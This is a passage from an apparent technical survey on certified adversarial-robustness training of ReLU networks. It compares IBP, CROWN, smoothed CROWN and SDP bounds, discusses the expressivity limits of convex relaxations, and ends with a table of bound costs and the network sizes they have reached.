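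| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in all four rows, as the explanation predicts. But PGPE makes IBP worse, so a developer would compare smoothed CROWN with ordinary IBP. Smoothed CROWN wins that comparison only in the two smaller boxes, by 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. Unlike the ordinary runs, the smoothed runs also started from adversarially trained weights, which may account for part of the differences between the two halves of the table.

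RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, with a five-layer network of 281,000 weights, smoothed CROWN reached 54.9% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 53.8%. With 1.25 million weights, the figures were 59.3% and 56.4%, and clean accuracy was higher too. Smoothed CROWN is impractical for the seven-layer network that gives the best results, because CROWN takes too much computation there even without smoothing.

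Smoothing explains only part of this success. On the five-layer network, CROWN without smoothing already certified 53.2%, against 45.4% for IBP, and RGS added less than two points. The paradox had therefore mostly disappeared without smoothing. The box was smaller than in the experiments of Jovanović and colleagues, and a strong verifier replaced the training bound at test time. Network size seems to matter as well, since IBP was still a point ahead on the three-layer network with the same box and verifier.

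The looser bound, IBP, still does better in large boxes. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, training the five-layer network with smoothed CROWN gave 25.3% certified accuracy, while IBP gave 29.1%. Continuing from the IBP-trained weights with smoothed CROWN raised this to only 29.3%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large boxes leave so many ReLUs unstable that the network needs the heavy regularisation IBP imposes. If so, looseness itself helps in large boxes, and even a perfectly smooth tight bound would do worse than IBP there.

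The computation is also hard to justify at present. Training the smaller five-layer network with smoothed CROWN took about 350 GPU-hours (160 passes over CIFAR-10 at about 2.2 GPU-hours each), while IBP took one hour.

### Which functions a bound can handle exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) studies which functions can be represented by a ReLU network on which a given bound is exact, meaning that the bound gives the true minimum and maximum over every input box. If no such network exists for a function, even a perfect optimiser can't find one.

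The tightness of the IBP bound depends heavily on how the network encodes the function. The ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals 1 for all positive $x$, but on the interval from 1 to 2 IBP only bounds it between 0 and 2. If the same function is written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1))$, IBP gives the exact value, because the outer ReLU caps the values of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ at 1. Baader and colleagues use this kind of nesting to show that IBP can be exact for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable.

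No way of writing $|x|$ as a ReLU network makes IBP exact. The triangle relaxation is exact on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. More generally, every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a network on which the triangle relaxation is exact. The same is true of CROWN with either of its two lower lines, provided it uses the same one throughout, but exponentially more networks work with the triangle relaxation. *Multi-neuron* relaxations, which bound several ReLUs of a layer jointly, can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, using a network with a single hidden layer.

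With two variables, none of the single-neuron bounds are exact, even for $\max(x, y)$. If this function is written as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for it makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. A follow-up, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), proves that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete, regardless of the resources used. They become complete if one can first replace the network with an equivalent one or divide the input region into convex pieces.

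Baader and colleagues cover IBP, CROWN, and the triangle and multi-neuron relaxations, but not SDP relaxations. For the same network computing $\max(x,y)$, a direct calculation gives an activation SDP bound of $\tfrac12(1 + \sqrt2) \approx 1.21$. This is tighter than the triangle bound but not exact, and the calculation doesn't settle whether another network for the maximum would do better.

These limits may matter little in practice. Baader and colleagues also recall an earlier theorem that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network brings IBP within that error of the exact range. Still, the limits suggest that a tighter bound leaves more networks to choose from, and so potentially better ones, if training can find them.

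### The gradient SDP bound under the same tests

The gradient SDP bound passes the continuity test. Its slope limit $L$ is a quarter of the largest value of $\langle M, P \rangle$ over a set of matrices $P$ that does not depend on the weights. No entry of $P$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so changing the weights changes $L$ by at most a quarter of the total absolute change in the entries of $M$. The eigenvalue form used in training is continuous for a similar reason, though both forms can have kinks.

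Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the degree of a ratio of polynomials, and an eigenvalue is generally not such a ratio, so their measure does not directly apply here. Their concern about local optima can still be checked. With the second layer fixed, $M$ is linear in the first-layer weights, so $L$ is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The penalty used in training is also jointly convex in the first-layer weights and the dual variables $c$, so it has no bad local minima along the first-layer directions that Jovanović and colleagues studied. The penalty is not jointly convex in both layers, however, and the classification loss isn't convex either.

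The five linear relaxations compute their limits $l$ and $u$ separately for each image, and the jumps occur where those limits change how a unit is treated. The gradient SDP bound has no such limits because, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out, it depends only on the weights. In the one-unit example, it avoids the jump by being loose on both sides of it. Its lower bound is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w)$, which equals CROWN's bound for positive $w$ but is 0 for negative $w$, where CROWN correctly gives 1.

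SDP training therefore probably never used a tight bound. Nobody has applied the tightness measure above to the gradient SDP bound, which certifies very little on ordinary networks. Nor has anyone published an IBP-trained network with the same 500 hidden units for comparison. The closest available comparison is with the network that Wong and Kolter trained on their linear bound. In the first test of the activation SDP bound, this network and the SDP-trained one both had a certified error of 20%. When Dathathri and colleagues later tested the two networks on 500 images, they verified 85.2% of the images for the SDP-trained network and 80.2% for the other. This single pair of networks neither confirms nor refutes the paradox for SDPs.

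### Why nobody scaled it up

There are four plausible reasons, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

The restriction to one hidden layer is the best-supported explanation. The derivation fails with a second layer. Switching to a convolutional network alone cut the certified error of Wong and Kolter's method on MNIST from 26% to under 6%, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues had found that widening their single layer barely improved accuracy. In the same paper, they reported that they were extending their approach to deeper networks. Their next bound handled depth, but they used it only to certify networks that had already been trained.

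Using one penalty for all inputs weakens the certificate. The SDP-trained network's certified error fell from 35% to 20% under a bound that took each image into account. Lipschitz-constrained networks also use a single constant for every input, yet they have reached 236 million weights. Using one value for all inputs therefore limits the quality of the results more than the size of the network.

The computation per step is probably not a serious obstacle for the gradient SDP bound. If the Lanczos method needs 50 multiplications per eigenvector, the nine eigenvectors in a step take about as much computation as passing 450 images forwards and backwards through the first layer, which is equivalent to one large batch. Computation is a serious obstacle for the activation SDP bound, because each region needs its own SDP.

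Optimisation difficulty is the explanation with the least support. The gradient SDP penalty is continuous and partly convex, and the certificate obtained during training came close to the one from solving the SDP fully. Training on the activation SDP bound was more delicate and failed on boxes, but the experiments do not show whether this was due to a bad loss surface or a loose bound.

The table compares the bounds used in training. "Step" means an ordinary training step, and the last column refers to the work named in the first column.

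| Bound | Depends on the input | Depth | Computation per step | Attack region | Largest network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SDP, Raghunathan and colleagues | No | One hidden layer | Nine top eigenvectors for ten classes | Box | 500 hidden units, 397,000 weights |
| Activation SDP, Soletskyi and Dalrymple | Yes, one region | Several layers, tested with two hidden | Linear system and full eigendecomposition per ADMM iteration | Ball; boxes only up to 5 dimensions | 240 hidden units, about 20,000 weights |
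| LipSDP with ADMM, Pauli and colleagues | No | Any, tested with one hidden | An SDP per ADMM iteration | Ball | 50 hidden units |
| LipSDP with a barrier, Pauli and colleagues | No | Any | A Cholesky factorisation, layer by layer | Ball | A convolutional network in an image generator |
| Sandwich layers, Wang and Manchester | No | Any | A matrix inverse per layer | Ball | 39 million weights |
| SLL, Araujo and colleagues | No | Any | Inverse of a diagonal matrix per layer | Ball | 236 million weights |
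| Linear bound, Wong and Kolter | Yes | Any | 100 to 1,000 steps on MNIST | Box | 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST |
| CROWN with RGS, Balauca and colleagues | Yes | Any, quadratic in depth | About 350 times the GPU time of IBP over a CIFAR-10 run | Box | 1.25 million weights |
| CROWN-IBP, Mao and colleagues | Yes | Any | 4 steps | Box | Seven layers, over 10 million weights |
| IBP, Mao and colleagues | Yes | Any | 2 steps | Box | Seven layers, about 17 million weights |
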